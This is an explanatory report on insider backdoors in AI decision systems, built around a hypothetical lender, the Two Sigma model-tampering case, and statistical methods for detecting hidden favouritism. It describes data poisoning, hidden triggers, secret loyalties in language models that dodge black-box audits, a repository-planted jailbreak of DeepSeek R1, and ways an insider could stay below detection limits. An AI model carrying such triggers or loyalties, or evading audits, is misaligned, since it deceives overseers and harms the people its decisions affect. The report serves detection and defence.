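# Insider Backdoors in AI Decision Systems: Detection, Attribution and Defence

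## What an insider backdoor in a decision system is

A decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides cases or makes forecasts about them, together with the data, code, model, thresholds and prompts it depends on. Banks use decision systems to assess loan applications, insurers to pick out suspicious claims, and tax authorities to choose returns for inspection. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes such a system behave differently when a particular condition holds. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date, a customer or a kind of case. When the trigger is absent, the system gives the same results as it would without the backdoor. An insider backdoor is one created by someone with legitimate access to the system, whether an employee, a contractor, an executive or a supplier.

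Research on backdoors began with image recognition, where a small visual mark could make a network misread a stop sign. The US intelligence research agency IARPA later ran a multi-year programme, TrojAI, to find backdoors in trained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) sets out the results. In the programme's scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from a third party and has to decide whether to trust it. An organisation that suspects an insider has the same doubt about its own system, but it has resources that a buyer usually lacks, such as earlier versions, logs and access to the staff who did the work.

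### From an application to an answer

A hypothetical lender receives 200,000 loan applications a year through 2,000 brokers and approves 62% of them. The data for each application consist of the applicant's details, which the broker submits, and a credit bureau record, which the system adds. Code then turns the data into features, the quantities the model uses: monthly debt as a share of income, months since the last missed payment, loan size and broker code. The model combines the features into a score from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores for applicants who look more likely to repay. The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 600, the system sends an offer to everyone who scores 600 or more and a refusal to everyone else. Fifty people can change some part of this process.

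Older scoring systems used rules that an analyst wrote by hand, such as deducting 50 points for a missed payment in the past year. Anyone who could read the rules knew the policy. The lender's staff trained their model instead, so nobody wrote down the rule that separates a good applicant from a bad one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the life of a predictive model into two stages. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its scores fit the known outcomes of past cases well. Parameters are the stored numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs; in a neural network they are mostly its weights. In the deployment stage, the finished model scores new cases.

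In hand-written software, an instruction to favour one broker is a line of text that a reviewer can find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI, that a person who slips doctored examples into the training data (data poisoning) leaves no such line, because the effect becomes part of what the model has learned. The difference is one of degree, since a scoring formula with twenty weights is still readable, and most decision systems keep a good deal of ordinary code around the model, where a reviewer may find a crude backdoor. But readable rules are becoming less common. Reese and colleagues describe data as a new way of coding, and give the example of spam filters, which programmers used to write by hand.

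### Normal behaviour, with an exception

One of the lender's brokers sends in 40 applications a year, and a hidden change to the scoring system adds 80 points to the score of each. If f(x) is the score that the unaltered system gives to application x, the altered system returns f(x) + 80 when x comes from that broker and f(x) otherwise. An applicant who applies through the broker and would have scored 540 now scores 620 and gets a loan.

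The change affects one application in 5,000. If this broker's customers resemble everyone else's, about 25 of the 40 would have got a loan anyway, so even a change large enough to pass all of them adds only 15 approvals to the lender's 124,000. The approval rate moves from 62.00% to 62.01%. Spot checks would probably miss the change too, since a random sample of 1,000 applications has an 82% chance of containing none from this broker. A change that raised every score would show up in the approval rate within days, but this one stays hidden because the system still treats the other 199,960 applications correctly.

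In laboratory work the trigger is often an artificial mark, such as a coloured polygon pasted onto a photograph. Reese and colleagues also describe triggers that occur naturally, such as a red car somewhere in the picture, and triggers that work only in combination, such as a patch that changes the label of one class of object but no other. The lender's trigger is natural. Every application carries a broker code, so nothing about the 40 files looks odd.

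It is hard to establish how often people do this in practice. According to Reese and colleagues, hidden triggers are not currently being found in real-world use, and trials of TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Banerjee and Aarne hold that attacks have already begun. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that let users of the language model DeepSeek R1 get round its safety rules. The two positions are closer than they sound, because that case involved a single outsider who then published the method. Both also offer little evidence about private decision systems, since nobody outside a lender scans its credit model and customers who are wrongly given a loan do not complain.

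### Bugs, policies, sabotage and loyalties

A backdoor differs from a bug in that somebody intended it, but the two can produce exactly the same output. If a data feed accidentally drops the existing debts of one broker's applicants, their scores rise as they would with a backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators met this problem on a large scale. A network that consistently misreads one kind of input may contain a backdoor or may simply be badly trained, and false alarms over ordinary errors were a problem for the detectors throughout the programme. The teams also found weaknesses they called natural trojans, which a model picks up from misleading regularities in its data, such as cows always appearing on grass. Outputs alone cannot establish intent, so the evidence has to come from the history of the change.

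An openly biased policy is also deliberate, but it is not hidden. The lender might decide to give 80 extra points to brokers with a long record of good loans, write this into its credit policy and have the board approve it. The policy may be unwise or even unlawful, but anyone entitled to read the file can see and challenge it. Adding the same 80 points without approval or documentation would be tampering, which means a deliberate change to a system that is unauthorised or concealed. Not all tampering is a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne treat a broad political slant in a language model as the least worrying way of subverting it, because the slant appears whenever an evaluator asks about politics, whereas a backdoor appears only if the evaluator happens to use the trigger.

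A backdoor lets an attacker steer a system, while sabotage breaks it. NIST makes the same distinction between integrity violations, in which an attacker gets a model to produce the results the attacker wants, and availability breakdowns, in which the attacker keeps other people from using it. A recent criminal case in Beijing was sabotage. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a news report from Hong Kong's 星島頭條, describes how an engineer named Wang used an old password to enter a server cluster that his department had already told its staff to vacate, and ordered the forced deletion of another department's files. By the time maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later, 89 TB of data had gone, including training material and models the company had built itself, and development had halted. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000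 yuan in damages. His employer knew of the loss the next day, whereas someone who plants a backdoor needs everyone to keep trusting the system.

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, its principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum. At one end, a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response, as with the 80 points. Further along, the model favours its principal in a wider range of circumstances, without a response fixed in advance. Their test models sit in between. If a user already held extreme views, the models encouraged extreme action that would benefit one politician, and otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where this condition held, at most 2.5% of those where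 it did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. A fixed-trigger backdoor trained for comparison worked nearly every time.

Banerjee and Aarne use the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. The lender's scoring model can't do this because it only returns a single number, but a language model that writes to applicants and reads their documents could.

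### Who the insiders are and what they want

The lender's fifty people include data engineers, modellers, software developers, credit-policy staff, system administrators and a few contractors. An insider does not have to be senior. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at the Chinese internet company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, and Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior engineers work directly on training data and weights while attracting less notice than an executive would. Executives and suppliers are insiders too, and may have the added advantage of controlling the inquiry. Some writers now extend the term "insider" to software, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies it to AI models that pursue goals their organisation did not intend.

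Money is the obvious motive at a lender. A broker who earns commission on each loan can share it with an employee who makes the loans go through. An insider can also profit alone. US prosecutors allege that a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma altered trading models in a way that raised his own pay. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless leave financially motivated groups off their list of leading threats, because they argue that tampering takes more skill than ransomware or data theft and pays less. They are writing about general-purpose models, where an attacker must guess how a biased answer will eventually produce a profit. Their argument is much weaker for a decision system, where the output is itself valuable, such as a loan, a contract or a licence.

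A developer with a grievance, such as feeling cheated of a promotion, may instead want the lender to lose money or face, and may set the trigger to a date after leaving the firm. Foreign states are unlikely to recruit a lender's developers, but recruitment is a serious risk for a system that screens visa applicants or network traffic. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists it alongside grievance and ideology, and adds that even leading AI developers admit they cannot yet defend themselves against insiders who work with an intelligence service. Someone near the top of an organisation may also seek power through a system that serves them personally, and a secret loyalty is more useful for that purpose than favoured loans.

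### What access makes possible

An outsider can see only the outputs of the lender's system. A dishonest broker, for example, can submit applications, note which ones succeed and adjust the next batch, or lie on the forms. In NIST's vocabulary, the broker has query access and some control over the data that reaches the deployed model. An insider may also control the training data, the model's parameters or the source code, and can use any of these to change how the system treats a truthful application.

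NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control of both the training data, to build in the response to a trigger, and the cases the model later sees, to present that trigger. At the lender, an employee builds in the response, and the broker presents the trigger by submitting applications as usual, since each one carries the broker code. The broker may be paying for the favour or may know nothing about it.

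Outsiders can also poison training data, by leaving doctored examples where they expect a developer to collect them. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot tell whether the examples will survive filtering or have any effect. An insider can read the filter, check whether the change took hold and try again. For large language models, the data that developers use in later stages of training is mostly private, so tampering with it generally requires an insider. Insiders also tend to know which tests a system must pass, and in a small team the person who alters the model may also have written the tests. Insiders can swap a model file between approval and release, and restore the approved one when they hear of an audit.

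### Three separate questions

Suppose an analyst at the lender notices that this broker's customers score higher than similar people who apply through other brokers. The lender first has to find out whether anyone has altered the system. The broker's customers may be more creditworthy in ways the comparison missed, or the approved design may contain a good reason for the difference.

If the system has been altered, the lender still has to find which change raised the scores. An extra line in the feature code, a batch of relabelled loans in the training data or a replaced model file could each raise the same 40 scores. A suspicious edit in the records isn't proof until someone shows that undoing it brings the scores back down.

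Establishing who made that change, and why, requires a different kind of evidence. A log may show which account edited a file and when, but not who was using the account or whether that person knew what the edit would do. The lender can restore a clean model and re-examine the 40 loans before it knows who made the change.

Courts also distinguish an act from its purpose. Wang said he had deleted the files because he thought nobody needed them. Prosecutors cited chat messages in which he had agreed to run an outside acquaintance's model on the company's machines, and concluded that he had been clearing space for it. In the United States, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. The theft convictions stood, but the judge later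 overturned the espionage conviction because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

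## Listing what can be changed and who can change it

To find out what raised one broker's scores, the lender first needs a list of everything that could have raised them. For each stored item that can alter a decision, the list shows who can write to it, who reviews changes to it and what trace a change leaves. Without a trace, an investigator may be able to show that a number is wrong, but not when it became wrong or which account changed it.

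It is better to draw up the list before anyone is under suspicion. Investigators who start from a suspect tend to examine only the parts that the suspect works on, and an insider who hears of the inquiry may start undoing their changes.

### Following one application backwards

A good way to make the list is to take one finished application and work backwards from the letter the applicant received, writing down everything the software read from storage. A system diagram is a poor substitute because it shows what the designers intended and often leaves out the spreadsheet that somebody added later.

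The last step before the letter is post-processing, which is anything the system does to a result after the model produces it. The lender's post-processing code refuses applicants under 18 whatever their score, and approves anyone on a short list of exceptions, mostly people who have won an appeal. An insider can get the broker's customers approved by adding them to that list, without changing the model.

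An insider could also change the threshold instead of the model. If the system applied a threshold of 520 to this broker and 600 to everybody else, it would approve exactly the same people as it would with a hidden change that adds 80 points, because f(x) + 80 reaches 600 exactly when f(x) reaches 520. Every score would still be correct, so an auditor who examined only the model would find nothing wrong.

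The score depends on the model's weights, which the lender keeps in a single file. Someone could swap that file for one that treats a particular broker differently. Other parameters are stored outside the file. The model cannot calculate with a broker code, so a separate table replaces the code of each of the 2,000 brokers with the share of that broker's past customers who failed to repay. Someone could change the favoured broker's figure from the true 8% to 1% in a few seconds, which would make all of that broker's applicants look safer.

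The code that calculates the features comes earlier in the process. Someone could change it to leave out the credit-card debts of this broker's applicants, which would lower their monthly debt as a share of income. The list should also include the training data and their labels, which are the recorded outcomes the model learns from. In the lender's case, each past loan is labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The broker has brought in about 125 loans in five years, and 10 of them defaulted. If somebody relabels those 10 as repaid, the next model will learn from data in which none of the broker's loans defaulted. The broker's default rate in the separate table will also drop from 8% to zero when someone next recalculates it, so the list should note which items feed into others.

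If the lender also uses a language model to extract each applicant's monthly income from payslips, the prompt (the written instructions sent to the model with every payslip) belongs on the list. An extra sentence about which payments count as income could raise the figure for only some applicants, and a colleague might mistake it for a harmless change of wording.

Logs are the system's records of what it did and who changed it. They don't affect decisions, but anyone who can edit them can hide a change to something else. Outside the lender, the credit bureau can alter its records and the language model's supplier can replace the model. The lender should record this even if it can't find out how many people at those firms have that access.

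### The lender's list

The lender should use the computers' permission settings to identify who can change each item, because job descriptions are unreliable. Wang, the engineer in the Beijing case, got in with an old password. The lender also has to count shared accounts, accounts that scheduled programs use, and administrators who can give themselves access. To test the traces, it can make a harmless change to each item and ask a colleague to work out from the records what happened.

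The lender's completed list looks like this:

| Part | Who can change it | Who reviews changes | Trace of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 9 data engineers | Nobody checks single records | Nightly copies, kept for 90 days |
| Labels | 4 data engineers, 2 contractors | A modeller checks the totals | Date of the last edit, but not the old label |
| Code, including features | 12 developers | A second developer | Every version, with author and reviewer |
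| Broker table and other parameters | 36 data engineers, modellers and developers | Nobody | None: the new value replaces the old one |
| Weights | 3 system administrators | A committee, when a new model is released | Date of the file |
| Threshold | 5 credit-policy staff | Head of credit | Signed entry in the policy file |
| Prompt | 8 developers | Nobody | Earlier wordings, but not their authors |
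| Exception list in post-processing | 6 credit-policy staff | Head of credit reads a monthly sample | Entry with name and reason |
| Logs | 3 system administrators | Nobody | None, if an administrator deletes the entries |

The broker table is the obvious weak point. Of the fifty people with access to some part of the system, 36 can edit it, nobody reviews the edits, and the old values are not kept. The code is much better protected, but that protection does not extend to the table. A developer reviewing the code sees only the line that looks up the broker's number, which is the same whether the number is 8% or 1%.

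Some of the reviews also cover less than they seem to. The committee approves a model on release, but an administrator can replace the file the following week, and the only trace is a new date on the file. The modeller checks the labels by comparing totals, which can miss small changes. If perhaps 31,000 of some 620,000 loans defaulted over five years, relabelling 10 defaults lowers the total to 30,990, and the modeller would probably attribute the difference to late payments.

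Sorting the entries by person also shows that three administrators can both replace the model file and delete the log entries about the replacement. Each permission may be reasonable by itself, since somebody has to install models and somebody has to maintain the logs, but together they allow one person to replace the model and remove the evidence.

### Two Sigma: locked code and open parameters

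Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that uses models to predict the prices of shares and other securities, also guarded its code but left its parameters open to change. The SEC (2025), which regulates US investment advisers, described the consequences when it settled charges against the firm. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has ruled on them.

According to the SEC's order, the firm restricted changes to its models' code but kept some of the models' parameters in a separate database. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that "numerous employees had unfettered access" to it. The SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in certain models could harm clients' returns. The firm did not address these weaknesses until August 2023, and had no written policies or procedures for them in the meantime.

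In November 2021, more than two and a half years after staff had raised the problem, a modeller began changing parameters in models the firm was already using to trade. By August 2023 the modeller had altered 14 of these models. The firm's approval process had covered them before release, much as the lender's committee approves a new model, but did not prevent anyone from editing the stored parameters afterwards.

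### What the altered parameters did

The modeller changed what the order calls decorrelation parameters. A firm that runs many models gains little from a new one that repeats the others' predictions. Decorrelation removes the overlap, so the new model contributes only the part of its forecasts that differs from theirs.

In a simplified version, let e be the forecast of the existing model for a stock, r the raw forecast of the new model, and c the decorrelation parameter. The new model's final forecast is then

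d = r − c × e.

At c = 1 the firm subtracts the existing forecast in full, and at c = 0 it subtracts nothing. The firm adds d to e to get the total on which it trades. With four stocks, and forecasts of price changes in per cent, the figures might be:

| Stock | Existing model (e) | New model, raw (r) | New model at c = 1 | Total at c = 1 | New model at c = 0 | Total at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
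| A | +2 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +5 |
| B | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| C | +2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| D | −2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −5 |

At c = 1, the new model's forecasts are uncorrelated with the existing model's. The correlation rises to 0.89 at c = 0, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the two always move together. At c = 0, the firm therefore counts the existing forecast twice and makes larger bets. For stock B, the total goes from −1 to −3.

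The change also makes the new model look better than it is. Suppose the firm invests $1 million for each percentage point of forecast, buying when the forecast is positive and betting on a fall when it is negative. Suppose also that the existing model is exactly right. At c = 1, the new model makes $20,000 on each of stocks A and D and loses $20,000 on each of B and C, so it earns nothing overall. At c = 0, it appears to earn $160,000, the same as the existing model, but all of that profit comes from forecasts the firm already had. If the existing model is exactly wrong instead, the firm loses a total of $160,000 at c = 1 and $320,000 at c = 0.

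Two Sigma's real calculations were no doubt far more complex, but the example shows why control over the code was not enough. A reviewer would approve the formula because it does not show the value of c stored in the database.

According to the SEC, this was concealed tampering, but it had no trigger in the strict sense because a lower value of c affects every forecast the model makes. By contrast, an edit to one row of the lender's broker table would be a backdoor, because the system uses that row only for the 40 applications a year that carry the broker's code.

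This change went on for 21 months, even though a change that is always in force should be easier to notice. Price forecasts are harder to check than a lender's approval rate, because returns vary for many reasons and there is no steady level to compare them with. People may also be less inclined to question a model that appears successful.

### Tickets without review

Two Sigma tightened its procedure in June 2022, seven months after the tampering began. Staff who wanted to change parameters in the database now had to submit a ticket, a written request in a tracking system, and an engineer would make the change. But the engineers didn't review the changes they made, and the tampering continued for another 14 months.

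A ticket records who asked for what and when. It also puts a second person between the request and the database, which can easily be mistaken for a review. But the engineer's job was to carry out the request, and an engineer who looks after a database may have no way of telling whether a new decorrelation value is sensible. The lender would have the same problem if it introduced tickets for its broker table. A request to change one broker's figure from 8% to 1% looks like a corrected error, and an engineer would have to check the broker's past loans to tell whether it was. The lender's list should therefore name a reviewer only if that person has the knowledge to judge the change and the authority to refuse it. If the second person merely types in the new value, the entry should be "nobody".

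Database monitoring finally exposed the changes in August 2023. Such monitoring avoids the difficulty of judging a model by its profits. If the approved value of c is 1 and the database contains 0, the mismatch is detectable however the market moved that day. But the method requires a trustworthy record of the approved value, which the lender's broker table lacks because each new figure overwrites the last.

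The SEC's order attributes the discovery to the database monitoring, but West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) traces the affair to January 2023, when an anonymous user of the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu posted a chart of their earnings in quantitative finance. The chart ended at $23.5 million for 2022, and people in the industry guessed that the user worked at Two Sigma. The post may have drawn attention to the firm, but the firm did not act until seven months later.

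### Gains, losses and the settlement

The changes led the firm to make investment decisions it would not otherwise have made. According to the order, some funds did better than they should have, by more than $400 million in total, while others did worse by about $165 million. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss* reports that Two Sigma had given clients slightly different figures in October 2023, with $450 million in gains and $170 million in losses. Bloomberg also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the funds that gained were ones employees had invested in.

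The tampering was harmful even though the gains exceeded the losses, because the gains and losses fell on different investors and the firm was taking positions that nobody had approved. Similarly, a lender could make money on loans prohibited by its own policy if a favoured broker's customers happened to repay.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to penalties of $45 million for each of its two advisory companies, $90 million in all. The settlement also covered a separate violation of whistleblower protection rules. The SEC found that the firm had required departing staff to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Such a requirement is especially harmful where insiders are the threat, because colleagues may be the only people who know about a weakness. The firm told InvestmentNews (*NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models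 for four years, fined $90M*) that it had reported the issue itself in 2023, promptly compensated the clients who lost money and since improved its procedures and oversight.

### The charges against Jian Wu

The SEC's announcement of the settlement did not name the modeller, who was not a party to it. In September 2025 the SEC brought a separate civil suit against Jian Wu, who had worked at Two Sigma since 2018. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says the complaint alleges that Wu told the firm at least 14 models he had created or helped to create were producing unique forecasts. His undisclosed changes had allegedly caused them, in effect, to replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. In the simplified example, this would mean presenting the model at c = 1 and running it at c = 0.

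Federal prosecutors announced the same day that they had charged Wu with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu obtained inflated pay of about $23 million for a single year and spent part of it on an apartment in Manhattan. Wu said he had earned $2.8 million the year before.

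Prosecutors also say that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. The lender's list leaves out test data, which do not enter directly into any decision, but whoever controls them can influence which model the committee approves, so the lender should add a row for them. When the firm uncovered the scheme, prosecutors say, Wu made more unauthorised changes to the parameters to conceal the earlier ones. Such edits can destroy the evidence if a database keeps only the current values, whereas a full history would preserve the original change and the attempt to hide it.

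All of this remains unproven. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025, and no arrest, plea or verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026. West Side Spirit reports that the government is seeking to have the apartment forfeited.

Wu had given his side in December 2023, before any charges, when he asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the people who had spoken about him to investors and journalists, whom he planned to sue for defamation. Bloomberg reported that he blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions". He said that researchers routinely changed their models after release to fix faults or update data, and that no formal policy required them to get approval. He also said he had no part in deciding whether the firm used a model or how much weight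 it gave the model, which was up to the portfolio management and trading group. The case ended in 2024, according to West Side Spirit.

The regulator's findings against the firm partly support the first part of this defence. If Two Sigma had no written policy and let many people edit the database, it is harder to show that a particular edit broke a rule. But the allegations that Wu described the forecasts as unique when they were not, and that he concealed his actions, do not depend on any approval policy. If they are true, his point about the portfolio group is weaker, because the group would have been choosing models based on false information about them. Whether he intended to deceive anyone is for a court to decide.

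The dispute also shows that a list of who can change each item should record who is allowed to. At the lender, 36 people can edit the broker table, and management has never decided which of them are allowed to. If one of them changed the favoured broker's figure to 1% and said that colleagues made such corrections all the time, the lender would have no written rule to cite against them.

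## Looking for tampering in the system's outputs

The lender's list shows how somebody could have raised one broker's scores. To check whether anybody did, the lender can start by studying its past decisions, which it can do without alerting the people who maintain the system. An analyst's impression that one broker's customers do unusually well is weak evidence, because a few brokers out of 2,000 will always look lucky. The lender needs a method that would have identified this broker without the analyst's hint.

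### Drawing cases at random

The simplest check is to draw some applications at random and ask an experienced underwriter to read the files. If a share p of all applications is affected and the lender draws n of them, the chance of drawing at least one affected application is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here p is 40 in 200,000, or 1 in 5,000. Wrong decisions are even rarer. The lender approved 37 of the broker's 40 applications last year, but about 25 of those would have passed without the extra 80 points, so the points led to about 12 wrong approvals.

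| Applications drawn | Chance of including one of the 40 raised scores | Chance of including one of the 12 changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 15,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If a backdoor affects a fraction p of cases, a random sample needs about 3/p cases for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. For a backdoor that affects one case in 5,000, that is 15,000 files. If an underwriter spends 20 minutes on each file, the review takes 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year.

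Even then, the underwriter may draw an affected file and see nothing wrong with it. The file for the applicant whose score went from 540 to 620 contains a genuine payslip and credit record and a score of 620, and the lender approves plenty of people with similar papers. The underwriter can't tell from the file that the score should have been 540. Random audits work much better for common faults. If the code miscalculates income for one applicant in fifty, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one case, and the underwriter can check the figure against the payslip.

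### Grouping decisions by who benefits

None of the 40 files stands out on its own, but together they have an approval rate of 92.5%. To judge whether that rate is unusual, the lender first sets a baseline, meaning the period, the outcome and the rate it will treat as normal. It should write these down before looking at any results, because an analyst who can choose the period afterwards can make almost any broker look suspicious. The lender chooses the last twelve months as the period and its overall approval rate of 62% as normal. Comparing this year with last year would be riskier as the only check, because the tampering may have started before last year and so look normal.

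The lender then groups the decisions by who benefits from them. It can group them by broker, since brokers earn commission, and also by the bank account that receives the money, the employer named on the payslip and the member of staff who handled the file. If an insider helped friends through twenty different brokers, no single broker's figures would look unusual, but several of the loans might go to the same account.

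For each broker, the lender asks how likely such a high number of approvals would be by luck. If every application has a 62% chance of approval, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k approvals out of 40 is

C(40, k) × 0.62^k × 0.38^(40 − k),

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k applications from 40. Adding the results for 37, 38, 39 and 40 gives about 1.3 in 100,000. Statisticians call this sum an exact binomial tail.

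The lender is testing 2,000 brokers, however, so a limit of 5% per broker could flag about 100 of them by chance in a year when nobody had tampered with the system. The lender therefore divides 5% by 2,000, a method known as the Bonferroni correction, and flags only brokers whose tail probability is below 2.5 in 100,000. This keeps the chance of any false alarm from luck at 5% or less. The favoured broker's tail probability is still below the limit.

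The margin is small, though. With 36 approvals instead of 37, the tail would be 7.7 in 100,000 and the lender would miss the broker. If the lender also looked for brokers with suspiciously few approvals, it would be making 4,000 comparisons, the limit would fall to 1.25 in 100,000, and a tail of 1.29 would be just too high. Every extra grouping lowers the limit further, so it is better to choose a few good ones in advance than to try everything. If the suspicion comes from outside the figures, such as from a colleague's tip about a named broker, the lender can test that broker alone and use the ordinary 5% limit.

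With so few applications, the method of calculation also matters. *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) describes how to monitor many hospital trusts at once and suggests that the methods suit other settings with many comparable units. One tool is the Z-score, the number of standard deviations between a result and its expected value. The favoured broker has 12.2 more approvals than the expected 24.8, and the standard deviation is 3.07, so Z is about 4.0. On the usual bell curve, the probability of a result at least that high is 3.5 in 100,000, which would wrongly clear the broker. The lender should use the exact sum for small groups.

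Some favours are too small for this test to detect. A broker with 22 applications a year can't be flagged even if the lender approves all of them, because that would happen by chance 2.7 times in 100,000, which is too often for the test to flag. Pooling several years of data helps if the tampering has lasted that long. An insider who knows the groupings and the limit can also keep a favoured broker just below the limit, so the lender should share both with as few people as possible.

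### Ruling out innocent causes

The figure of 1.3 in 100,000 is the chance of such a result if only luck is at work, not the chance that the broker is innocent. Suppose 1,000 lenders run the test and one has a backdoor that the test catches. The corrected limit allows false alarms at up to 5% of the others, so up to 50 lenders might investigate a broker who was only lucky.

Statisticians know this problem from criminal cases against nurses and doctors. Britain's Royal Statistical Society (RSS) notes that suspicions of medical murder often begin with a surprising number of deaths among one professional's patients, and it has major concerns about how investigators analyse and interpret such clusters. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that, unlike in most murder inquiries, it may be unclear in these cases whether anyone was killed at all.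 The lender likewise may not know whether anyone tampered with its system, so it should look for an innocent explanation before it looks for a culprit.

The most likely innocent explanation is case mix, meaning that the broker's customers may be better borrowers. Suppose that, at other brokers, the lender approves 80% of applicants with a clean payment record and 44% of the rest, and that half of all applicants have a clean record. If 35 of this broker's 40 customers had one, the lender would expect 30.2 approvals instead of 24.8. There would then be about a 0.4% chance of 37 or more approvals, which is far too high to flag one broker among 2,000. In fact, 20 of the 40 have a clean record, the same share as among all applicants, so this kind of case mix doesn't explain the extra approvals.

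For this comparison, the lender should take the payment records directly from the credit bureau. If it used the system's own features and an insider had altered them, the broker's customers would look like better borrowers and the adjustment would hide the tampering.

Drift is a gradual change in the applicants, the economy or the data. When interest rates fall and more people qualify, approvals rise at every broker, so comparing brokers over the same months controls for this. Drift can also affect one broker, for example if it opens an office beside a large hospital and starts to attract well-paid staff. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written jointly with two other US bank regulators, treats changes in clients, products and market conditions as things to monitor in any model. The lender's broker sent in about 200 applications over the previous five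 years and got about 125 loans, or 62.5%. Its customers therefore did no better than others in those years, and the lender should ask what changed this year.

Bugs are harder to exclude. A bug often affects all the brokers that share a component, such as an upload form, so the lender should check what this broker shares with others. If 60 brokers use the same form and approvals are up at all of them, a faulty form is more likely than 60 separate favours. If only one broker is affected, a bug is still possible. Comparing the date of the jump with the dates when staff released code or edited the broker table may help.

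### Re-scoring past cases with a second model

A more direct way to deal with case mix is to rescore every past application with a model that another team has built independently, then compare the two decisions for each applicant. This team works from the bureau's records and the original repayment records, and doesn't use the main system's feature code, broker table or training labels. Nobody who can alter the main system should be able to alter the second one. The Federal Reserve guidance, which isn't enforceable, mentions comparison with other models as one practical way to assess a model's design.

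Disagreement between the models is normal. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that models predicting whether offenders will reoffend can have almost the same accuracy yet give highly conflicting predictions about individuals. On synthetic data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found more conflicts for unusual cases close to the decision boundary and for minority groups. A single applicant whom the main model approves and the second model refuses is therefore not evidence of tampering.

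Disagreements between the two models are more suspicious when they are concentrated in one place and go in the same direction. Suppose the models disagree on 6% of all applications, and in half of these cases the main model approves someone whom the second model refuses. The lender would expect about one such approval among 40 applications, but the favoured broker has 12. If each application independently had a 3% chance, the probability of 12 or more would be about 1.4 in a billion. The true probability is higher, since the models are more likely to disagree about applicants near the threshold, who may cluster at one broker. But the result is still much stronger evidence than the one from approval rates, because the lender now compares each decision with a second judgement of the same applicant instead of with the average outcome for all applicants.

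The lender must still check whether the approved design explains the gap. The main model uses each broker's past default rate, and the second model doesn't. This broker's true rate is 8%, against about 5% for the whole portfolio, so the main model should score its customers slightly lower than the second model does. It scores them higher, so the approved design doesn't explain the gap.

Re-scoring fails if both models learn from the same altered data. If the second team had trained on the labels in which somebody marked this broker's ten defaults as repaid, its model might have favoured the same customers. Small favours can also go unnoticed among the two models' ordinary disagreements. The lender can re-score only cases for which it kept the original inputs.

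When a language model writes free text, there may be no correct answer to compare it with. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) instead compare a model with several built by other companies. They ask all the models the same questions, convert each reply into a list of numbers so that replies with similar content lie close together, and measure how far each model's replies lie from the rest. A second language model also scores the replies for evasiveness and one-sided framing. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 stood well apart from the others when DeepSeek itself ran it, but not when Amazon did. On 100 questions about US politics, neither version stood out. The US questions serve as a control, because a model that differed only in style would have stood out on them too.

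Arbabi and Kerschbaum also trained copies of a small model on sets of answers in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from DeepSeek's own service. The measured distance grew with that share, so the method responds to the size of a known bias. However, its results depend on which models the auditor compares, and most of the models they compared were Western. It also tests only topics the auditor already suspects.

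### Changing one attribute at a time

A paired test submits the same case twice with a single difference. The lender takes one of the 40 applications, replaces the broker code with that of another broker whose past default rate is also 8%, and compares the two scores. Under the approved design, the scores should match. If the score drops by 80 points, something in the system is responding to the broker code. Testing all 40 applications takes 80 runs, and luck, case mix and the economy don't affect the result because each pair uses the same applicant.

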